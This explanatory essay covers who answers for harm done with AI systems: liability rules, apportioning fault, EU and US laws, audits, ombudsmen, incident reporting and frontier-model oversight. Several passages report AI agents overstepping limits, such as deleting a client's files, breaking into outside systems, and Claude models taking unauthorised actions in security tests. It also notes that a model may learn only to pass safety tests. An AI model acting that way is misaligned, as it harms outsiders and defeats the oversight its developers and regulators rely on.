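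Even so, someone can be responsible for harm without ever having to answer for it. Medsker and Virmani think accountability fails because many parties contribute to a harm, AI agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing legal rules don't fit the way such systems fail. Moffatt's case had almost none of these difficulties. He dealt with one company, had a screenshot of what the chatbot had told him, and could show that it was false by opening another page of the same website. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether Air Canada or the chatbot's developer was more at fault, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts because it is a small-claims decision.

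The patients who sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in November 2023 have had a harder time and are still waiting for a trial. The woman who was refused a loan might not get even that far. She would have to find out that the bank's record was wrong, show that the mistake had affected her score, and work out whether to sue the bank or the software company. Neither company has to answer for her refusal until she has done all of this, though the philosophers may well be right that somebody is responsible for it.

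## Who pays under liability law when several parties share the fault?

The refused loan applicant would have to prove different things under different kinds of liability. Under *negligence*, she would have to show that the bank or the software company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that it could have foreseen. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. *Product liability* covers harm from defective products. In the EU it is strict, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. In most US states, claims about a product's design or warnings depend on what its maker could reasonably have done, so they resemble negligence claims.

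Suppose a hospital's AI program overlooks a broken hip on an X-ray, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient goes home and makes the fracture worse. To win a negligence case against the hospital, she has to point to something careless, such as a radiologist who spent ten seconds on the image. To win a product liability case against the developer, she has to show that the program was defective. One missed fracture doesn't prove that, because no program finds all of them. If developers were strictly liable for every error, she would only have to show that the program's mistake caused her injury. But no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

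American courts haven't resolved whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the point.

The loan applicant has a further problem because she lost money but suffered no injury. In negligence cases, courts in many countries rarely award compensation for a purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship. In the United States, she would probably have a better claim under credit reporting law, or under discrimination law if the program had treated her worse because of her race or sex.

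The employee who clicked "confirm" would seldom have to pay. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer generally pays for harm that its employees carelessly cause in their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold that made the employer liable for other defendants' shares too. A court can therefore make a bank pay for its reviewer's mistake even if the bank publicly blames him, though he can still lose his job over it.

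### Why proof is hard

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied to its answer. This information may be split among several suppliers, or no supplier may hold it.

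Suppose the software company updates its program in June and the loan applicant sues in October. The bank can run her application again, but the new version might score her 600 instead of 540, and nobody could tell whether the old version had counted the repaid debt. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but that won't help if the company never recorded how the old version reached its score.

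Human review can also make it harder to prove that carelessness caused the harm. In a negligence case, the injured person normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. But even attentive reviewers miss many errors. When the dermatology assistant CORA was wrong, the physicians using it gave the right answer only 34% of the time. If a careful radiologist would have caught the missed fracture 34% of the time, the patient can't show that a careful review would probably have prevented the harm, even if the actual review was careless. Some courts, mostly in medical cases, award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery. She might do better to argue that the hospital was careless to rely on a review that catches only a third of errors.

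### One loss of $100,000

Suppose a company, the deployer, runs an AI agent that its customers use over the internet. A bookkeeper tells the agent to tidy up a client's server, and it deletes files worth $100,000 to the client. A jury finds the company 60% at fault for letting the agent delete files without asking, the bookkeeper 30% at fault for careless instructions, and the client 10% at fault for keeping no backup. The bookkeeper has no money or insurance.

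| Rule | What the client receives |
|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the client can collect everything she is owed from either defendant | $90,000 |
| The others absorb the bookkeeper's share in proportion to their fault | about $85,700 |
| Any fault by the victim bars compensation | $0 |

The facts and the percentages are the same in each row. In the first row, the client bears the bookkeeper's $30,000 as well as her own $10,000. In the second, the company pays the bookkeeper's share and can try to recover it from him, though he has nothing. In the third, the company and the client split his $30,000 six to one. Under the last rule, which applies in Maryland and a few other parts of the United States, the client recovers nothing because her backup was missing.

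Both the company and the client can reasonably object to bearing the unpaid share. The company would pay 90% of a loss for which it was 60% to blame, while the client would bear 40% when she was only 10% to blame.

Many states use a threshold instead. In Texas, a defendant generally has to pay the others' shares only if it is more than 50% at fault. If the jury had found the company 51% at fault and the bookkeeper 39%, the client would receive $90,000. With the fault split 50% and 40% between them, she would receive $50,000. Tennessee has a similar threshold for victims, who receive nothing if they are at least half to blame.

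### Where blame for the AI goes

These rules start from the percentages of fault a jury chooses, and a jury can't give any share to the AI system because it isn't a legal person. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the blame they want to put on the AI.

The mock jurors were 199 American adults, and each judged two of four invented cases. In one, a fraudster cloned a woman's voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, a chatbot's weight-loss plan harmed someone with kidney problems, an AI system leaked an author's manuscript, and an AI agent deleted business files. In the first phase, the jurors learned a simplified legal test of fault and divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault and divided the fault again without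 it. In the third, they learned some of the rules on compensation and could change their percentages while a calculator showed who would pay what.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI more often in the cases where the researchers had made the company partly responsible. They gave the AI some fault in about 40% of answers on the leaked manuscript, but in fewer than 10% on the weight-loss plan. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

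How much of this blame then moved to the victim or the user depends on how it is measured. Three participants each gave the victim 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. When the AI was removed from the list, one of them gave its whole share to the company. Another gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, which raised all three shares in proportion. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company received less blame than before.

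If the company should be responsible for everything its AI does, only the first of these answers is acceptable, and blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If people may scale up the remaining shares, only the third answer counts as a shift, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people push the AI's blame onto other people, because the higher one depends on a principle that nobody had told them to apply. But the experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the 27% may just be people changing their minds.

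Shifts like these can cost a victim a lot. Suppose the jurors in the case of the deleted files wanted to assign 40% of the fault to the company, 30% to the bookkeeper, 10% to the client and 20% to the AI. If they move the AI's share to the company, the percentages match the worked example, and the client gets $60,000 when each party pays only its share. If they split the AI's share between the bookkeeper and the client, the client gets $40,000.

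Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for states that normally make each party pay only its share. Joint and several liability would apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. Under the split just described, the client would receive $80,000. She would recover the money she lost when blame moved to the bookkeeper, who can't pay, but not the money she lost when blame moved to her. In about a quarter of the 97 answers, blame moved to the victim alone. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous substances.

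The exception would also apply to users. If the company went bankrupt, a user who was 5% at fault and owned a house might have to pay the company's share of the damages as well. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the exception to businesses.

Jurors who know that joint and several liability will make a slightly at-fault company pay everything might assign fault to a company they consider blameless. There was little sign of this in the third phase. Participants in the relevant group had found the company blameless in 58 answers before they learned about joint and several liability, and they changed only two of those answers to give it some fault afterwards. Some people did seem to adjust their findings to change the payout. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid a rule that would have left him with nothing, and otherwise repeated the same explanation. The estimated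 effect of joint and several liability was 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5, so a noticeable effect remains possible.

Real juries may behave differently. The participants worked alone from short descriptions, heard no lawyers or witnesses and didn't have to reach agreement with anyone. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. The cases also treated the AI's developer and deployer as one company, on the assumption that businesses can divide their responsibility by contract. The experiment therefore doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a bank and its software supplier.

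### Europe's rules for injuries and for refusals

The EU has gone further than any US state in making developers pay. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The European Union's directive counts software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. The manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can't escape this liability by contract with the victim. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from either.

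The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Injured people had trouble gathering evidence under the 1985 rules, as the Commission acknowledged in a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A claimant with a plausible case can now have a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may then try to disprove the presumption.

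One provision particularly relevant to human oversight bars a manufacturer from paying less because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If the hospital's program was defective, its developer owes the patient just as much even if the radiologist should have noticed the fracture. The developer could still argue that the program wasn't defective, since its instructions told radiologists to check every image. The patient could answer that courts must consider a product's foreseeable use, and that decades of research on automation bias make careless checking foreseeable. It will probably be years before a court decides between these arguments.

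The directive doesn't help the loan applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a refused loan or a lost job. It also generally doesn't make the bank liable for merely using the program, unless the bank substantially modified it. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, and a manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time.

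A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help people in her position. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including those against deployers. If a claimant proved that a company had breached certain duties, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims now depend on 27 sets of national rules.

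She has one European remedy. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, which include a duty to keep personal data accurate. If the bank and the software company were both responsible for the breach, she could claim the full amount from either. But she would have to prove that the outdated debt had harmed her.

### Colorado, Connecticut and California

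The Colorado General Assembly's new act makes developers and deployers each pay according to their relative fault when an AI-influenced decision breaks the state's discrimination laws. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. The act creates no new joint and several liability. If a court awarded a rejected tenant $100,000 and found the landlord 70% at fault and a bankrupt software company 30%, the tenant might therefore get only $70,000.

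The act also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. But developers may still be able to shift responsibility through their manuals. They aren't liable for unintended uses, so Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) advises them to document which uses they intend and which are inappropriate. A developer could define the intended use so narrowly that few customers stay within it, although under the act, intended use also depends on how the developer advertised and configured the product.

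The fault rule covers only discrimination. It doesn't help an applicant who was refused because of an outdated record if her race or sex played no part. But for three years companies must keep records showing that they complied with the act, and developers' records must include version numbers and change logs. These records could help anyone who sues under another law.

Colorado and Connecticut have ruled out the defence that a computer made the decision. In Colorado, using automated technology is no defence to any liability under state or federal law. Connecticut's 2026 act applies the same principle to employment discrimination. It also lets courts consider whether the employer had tested its system for bias, which gives employers a reason to test beforehand.

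California's version is the broadest. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. That would rule out an argument like Air Canada's, which denied responsibility for its chatbot. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else, such as the company that made the system.

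The federal government may challenge some of these laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer protection law may override even Colorado's narrower act, Arnold & Porter reports. The agency objected that the act's liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs. A policy statement can't repeal a state law, but a company could cite it in court.

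### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both to widen AI developers' liability and to narrow it. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law. The same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield developers from many civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product, provided they publish technical information about it. Her proposal relies on trained professionals being able to judge the output, which the experiments with physicians give good reason to doubt. It would also leave patients to claim against their doctor, the person least able to fix the model.

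Several proposals followed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would matter to people like the loan applicant, who never signed a contract with the developer.

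Other drafts combine new duties with limits on the states. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published one that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Injured people might be better off with a federal duty of care that they can enforce in court than with Colorado's rule on dividing fault, but a duty that only a federal agency can enforce would bring them no compensation.

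Congress had passed none of these by early December. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability for the new Congress in January. President Trump could veto them.

### When the deployer is a government

People harmed by a government's use of AI often face an extra obstacle, because states can't always be sued without their consent. The US federal government has allowed many negligence claims since 1946, but not claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. An agency could argue that adopting a risk-scoring program was such a decision. People can sue individual officials for violating their constitutional rights, but only if earlier cases had clearly established the right, and few cases deal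 with a new technology. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation.

Suppliers can sometimes share this protection. In 1988, the US Supreme Court ruled that makers of military equipment are shielded from claims over its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of the dangers it knew about. If courts applied this rule to military AI, someone harmed by the AI might be unable to claim from either the army or the developer.

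Even a successful claim can take years, as one in Michigan did. From 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS that accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The state later re-examined more than 22,000 accusations that the program had made without human involvement and found about 93% of them wrong. Some of the victims sued in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, and then that they couldn't claim money for a violation of the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the second argument in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million.

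Large groups of victims can also get compensation through political pressure. The Dutch government offered €30,000 to each parent wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. In 2020 Australia agreed to pay Robodebt victims A$112 million on top of refunds, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A single person wrongly refused a benefit by a program cannot exert that kind of pressure.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

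Compensation is only one purpose of liability. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That party will then take only the precautions that cost less than the harm.

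Which party can prevent an error most cheaply depends on the error. If the bank's records are out of date, it is the bank. If the program is biased and 50 banks use it, the developer might correct it once for $200,000, while separate corrections by each bank at $20,000 would cost $1 million in total. The reviewer will seldom be the cheapest choice. The bank with 400 decisions a day would need nearly ten employees to read every file properly, at a cost of perhaps $600,000 a year, and they would still miss errors.

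If companies can bargain easily, the law doesn't need to pick the right one to hold liable, because a liable bank, for example, could pay the developer to correct the program. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a discussion in Singapore where participants observed that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because regulators hold the banks responsible. But a small clinic that licenses the same model as thousands of others has to accept the standard terms or go without the model.

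Making one party responsible isn't always enough, either. In the earlier hot potato example, neither company would buy a $40,000 fix because each expected to lose only $15,000. If the law made one company pay every claim, that company would expect to lose $30,000 and still not buy the fix, because most of the people harmed never claim. Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages. If three in ten victims claim, each award would have to be about 3.3 times the loss. Regulators' fines could also make up for the missing claims, without giving a windfall to the few who sue.

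Critics of wider liability worry most that it will discourage innovation, because a developer pays for the harm its program does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a program misreads 2% of scans and the doctors it would help misread 9%. A developer that had to pay for every error might keep the program off the market, and patients would be worse off. This objection applies mainly to strict liability, since a careful developer isn't liable under a negligence rule.

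Medicine provides some evidence that lawsuits against suppliers can reduce innovation. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued the suppliers of the plastics in them, and some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in medical implants then fell substantially. Congress shielded the suppliers in 1998. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model can plausibly compare itself to those suppliers. The participants in Singapore debated this comparison and thought that a developer whose design choices shape the final product is more like the maker of a component than a supplier of raw material. The comparison is also weak because a developer can often monitor and update its model after selling it.

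Insurance could soften the effect on innovation. In a 1944 case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they have little on AI. One fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

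Without insurance, liability deters a small company only up to the value of what it owns. A start-up with $1 million faces the same bankruptcy whether its program does $2 million of harm or $200 million. Joint and several liability protects the victim if another liable party can pay, but that party might be a rural clinic that was 10% at fault. A threshold like the one in Texas would protect the clinic and leave the patient with most of the loss. The EU lets large manufacturers agree not to recover money from small companies that supplied them with faulty software. This protects the small supplier and still compensates the victim, but it works only if a larger company is involved and agrees to it.

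## Which institutions have been proposed to make someone answerable?

Courts can order compensation only after someone has sued and proved a case. Other institutions could hold someone accountable sooner, or without a lawsuit.

A welfare agency buys a program that scores households for fraud risk. In one year it flags 2,000 households, of which 1,200 have done nothing wrong. Staff must approve each flag before payments stop. They clear 120 of the innocent households and approve the other flags, so 1,080 innocent households lose an average of $3,000 each, or about $3.2 million in total. The director says staff made the decisions, staff say they trusted the score, and the supplier says the score was only advice.

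### Approval before use

Green would make an agency's leaders answer for an algorithm before the agency uses it. Under his proposal, called *institutional oversight*, the agency must write a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that the planned human review works. It must then publish the report and get approval from the public or an elected body before it may use the algorithm.

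The report must first address whether an algorithm should be used for the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, he weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous tests for that task and on openness about its code and training data. A well-tested algorithm can largely handle decisions that follow fixed rules, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. If a decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

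Fraud is hard to place in this scheme. Comparing a claimant's reported income with her tax record takes little discretion, but deciding whether she meant to deceive takes a lot. The agency might therefore win approval for the comparison but not for the decision about her intent.

To show that human review works, the agency would first run quick experiments with members of the public and then test its own staff. After adopting the program, it would keep tracking their overrides. In the example, these experiments would have shown staff clearing only 10% of the innocent households. If staff also cleared 2% of the 800 households that had committed fraud, the agency could still have claimed that their review improved on the program, because it removed 120 errors and added 16. Green says the meaning of "improves" depends on the context. Whoever approves the program would therefore also need to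 set a limit on wrongful accusations.

Green points to two existing procedures as models for the approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. US federal agencies have to publish draft regulations, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Green expects blame to shift from staff to leaders, because people would ask why leaders adopted the program instead of why a clerk approved a flag. He doesn't exempt staff entirely, but he thinks leaders shouldn't be able to blame them for failing at a task when there was no evidence they could do it.

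Amsterdam came close to trying this with Smart Check, a program it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city tested the program for bias, corrected it, hired outside consultants and consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates. Despite the council's opposition, the city ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The bias came back in a different form, with the program now wrongly flagging more women and Dutch nationals, and the program was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. These results led the city to abandon the project.

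Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on a program it never put into regular use. The Dutch government offered the same amount to about 17 of the parents in the childcare benefits scandal, so the test was cheap if it prevented even a small disaster. But a small town couldn't afford one for every program it buys. Delay has costs too. San Diego passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022 that covered hundreds of technologies, and narrowed it in 2024 after reviews fell behind. If an agency's manual checks are worse than the new program, people suffer while it waits for approval. (Green notes that an agency which turns down an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways.)

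Box-ticking is probably the more serious danger. The agency writes the report on its own program, perhaps with the supplier's help, and may choose tests it expects to pass. Few city councillors can tell a good experiment from a bad one. Once the council approves the program, the director can also use that approval as a defence. Green wants monitoring after adoption but proposes no penalty for bad results.

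### One named officer

Britain tried to stop this kind of evasion in banking. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, a named executive answers for each important part of a bank's business. Regulators approve these executives in advance, and a written statement sets out their duties. If the bank breaks the rules in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban that person, but only if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

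An executive can be held answerable for a failure involving a supplier's software, as happened at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and many of them had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to check the sister company's assurances that it was ready.

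In the welfare example, the written duties of the agency's head of payments would include the fraud program. She would have to show a regulator how she had checked the supplier's accuracy claims and whether staff had time to read the files. She couldn't defend herself just by saying that a clerk had approved a flag.

The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is limited. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, nearly all the firms surveyed said it had improved behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator so. Regulators have fined few individuals under it, and Abarca's fine came five years after the failure. An agency could also give the title to someone with no power to stop a purchase, making that person a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they could not prevent.

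US federal agencies have had chief AI officers since 2024, but they don't face comparable penalties. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to test AI before using it in high-impact decisions, such as those about benefits, and to offer a way to appeal. The chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, but must report the waiver to the White House budget office. The administration has also described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and a duty to promote AI makes them badly placed to refuse it. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which run much of the American welfare system.

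### Audits in New York City

Government tests and independent audits are popular with the public, but New York City's experience shows how little an audit law can achieve. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool unless a discrimination lawsuit stops it.

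For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score against other factors may well be exempt, so human involvement can exempt employers from this law too. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

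The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. Fines start at $500 and rise to at most $1,500 for each later violation, so a large employer may rather risk a fine than publish a bad ratio.

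A similar law for welfare agencies would have produced a table of how often the fraud program flagged each group. If the program had wrongly accused all groups at the same rate, the table would have shown no problem, and 1,080 innocent households would still have lost their benefits. A more useful audit would thoroughly investigate a random sample of flags. A sample of 200 would have shown that about 60% were wrong, give or take seven percentage points. The law would then have to set the error rate at which the agency must stop.

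### Appeals and ombudsmen

The 1,080 households could also appeal. The agency would then have to justify each decision to a tribunal, using the evidence in the claimant's file, and pay the benefits if it couldn't. In the inspector general's data on American nursing facilities, patients and doctors appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. At those rates, about 185 of the households would get their benefits back and almost 900 wouldn't.

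The timing of an appeal also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients the chance of a hearing before it stops their payments. Households that ask for a hearing can still pay for food while they wait, but those that don't open the letter offering one lose their benefits anyway. A better rule might require the agency, after, say, ten successful appeals, to re-examine every flag based on the same evidence. Without such a rule, the agency's leaders can refund the few people who complain and treat each case as a one-off.

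An ombudsman can look for patterns across many cases, but in most countries can only recommend a remedy. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman recommended that the tax administration compensate the families in a case he had investigated, but they waited years for the money.

In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2017 and suggested improvements without settling whether it was lawful. The government cited the report to defend the scheme, which continued until 2019. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. An ombudsman who depends on an agency for documents can therefore end up lending it credibility. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a bank if the customer accepts its decision, but governments have rarely given an ombudsman such power over themselves.

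### Reporting incidents, as in aviation

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions as evidence. These protections make it easier for people to be honest about what went wrong, but the investigation itself doesn't make anyone pay fines or damages.

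A clerk at the welfare agency could use such a system to report that the program was flagging people because of outdated records. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax administration, might have used one. In 2017 she wrote in an internal memo that the administration had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. If an outside body had received it in 2017, that body could have investigated.

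An agency would need some trigger for an investigation, such as an unusual number of successful appeals, because a wrongful benefit cut, unlike a plane crash, looks like any other. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, to a national authority. California has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but that term covers dangers such as losing control of a model and wouldn't include false accusations of fraud.

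A company can also overlook its own incidents, and preparing for an outside review can help reveal them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of such tests but missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth incident in the missing records in August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

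An investigator should also be independent of everyone involved. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 tests of a Claude model's hacking skills. In nine, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was the institute's standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report in August, and Anthropic published its account in October. Both may be accurate, but an aviation investigator would have examined the institute's choices as well as Anthropic's model.

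### Private inspectors and insurers

Few governments employ enough people who can test AI, so the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private firms to regulate it. A government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of wrongful accusations, and each supplier would have to hire a licensed firm to check that its program met the standard. A supplier that failed could lose its certificate, and a firm that approved bad programs could lose its licence.

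One weakness is that the supplier chooses and pays its inspector. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Errors in a fraud-detection program are harder to measure than factory pollution, so an inspector would have even more room to please the supplier.

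An insurer that covered the welfare agency would have its own money at stake, so it might inspect the fraud program first, as American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s. But it would care mainly about the claims it expected to pay. If 17% of the wrongly accused households recovered their losses, the insurer would face claims of about $550,000 for $3.2 million of harm, and a thorough inspection might not be worth its cost. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers generally do less to reduce risk than advocates of this approach expect.

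A certificate can also protect a developer from liability. SB 813, a California bill of 2025 that didn't pass, would in its original form have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Such a defence would let a developer cite the approval of an inspector that owes the injured person nothing.

### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

Most of these designs concern whoever uses an AI system, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes rules for the companies that build the most capable models. His outline for federal law would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for risks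 such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. If a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process.

Developers would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Two further principles concern speed. The first is a limit meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The second principle is legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

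This plan makes the developer answer to the government. The evidence comes from tests and from people inside the company, and the sanction is severe. It is unclear whether anyone can do the tests well enough. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and pointed out that the framework's third-party audits relied on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If a company reports that its model passed a test of good behaviour, an outsider can't easily tell whether training made the model safe or only taught it to pass.

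Besides its threshold for deaths, Anthropic's earlier draft bill set a threshold of $1 billion in damage for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). More than 300 welfare agencies would have to make the mistake in the example before the harm reached $1 billion. This isn't a flaw in a plan aimed at catastrophes, but the plan would do almost nothing for people wrongly accused by an ordinary program.

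### What outside reviewers have achieved at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outside scrutiny can add before any law requires it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

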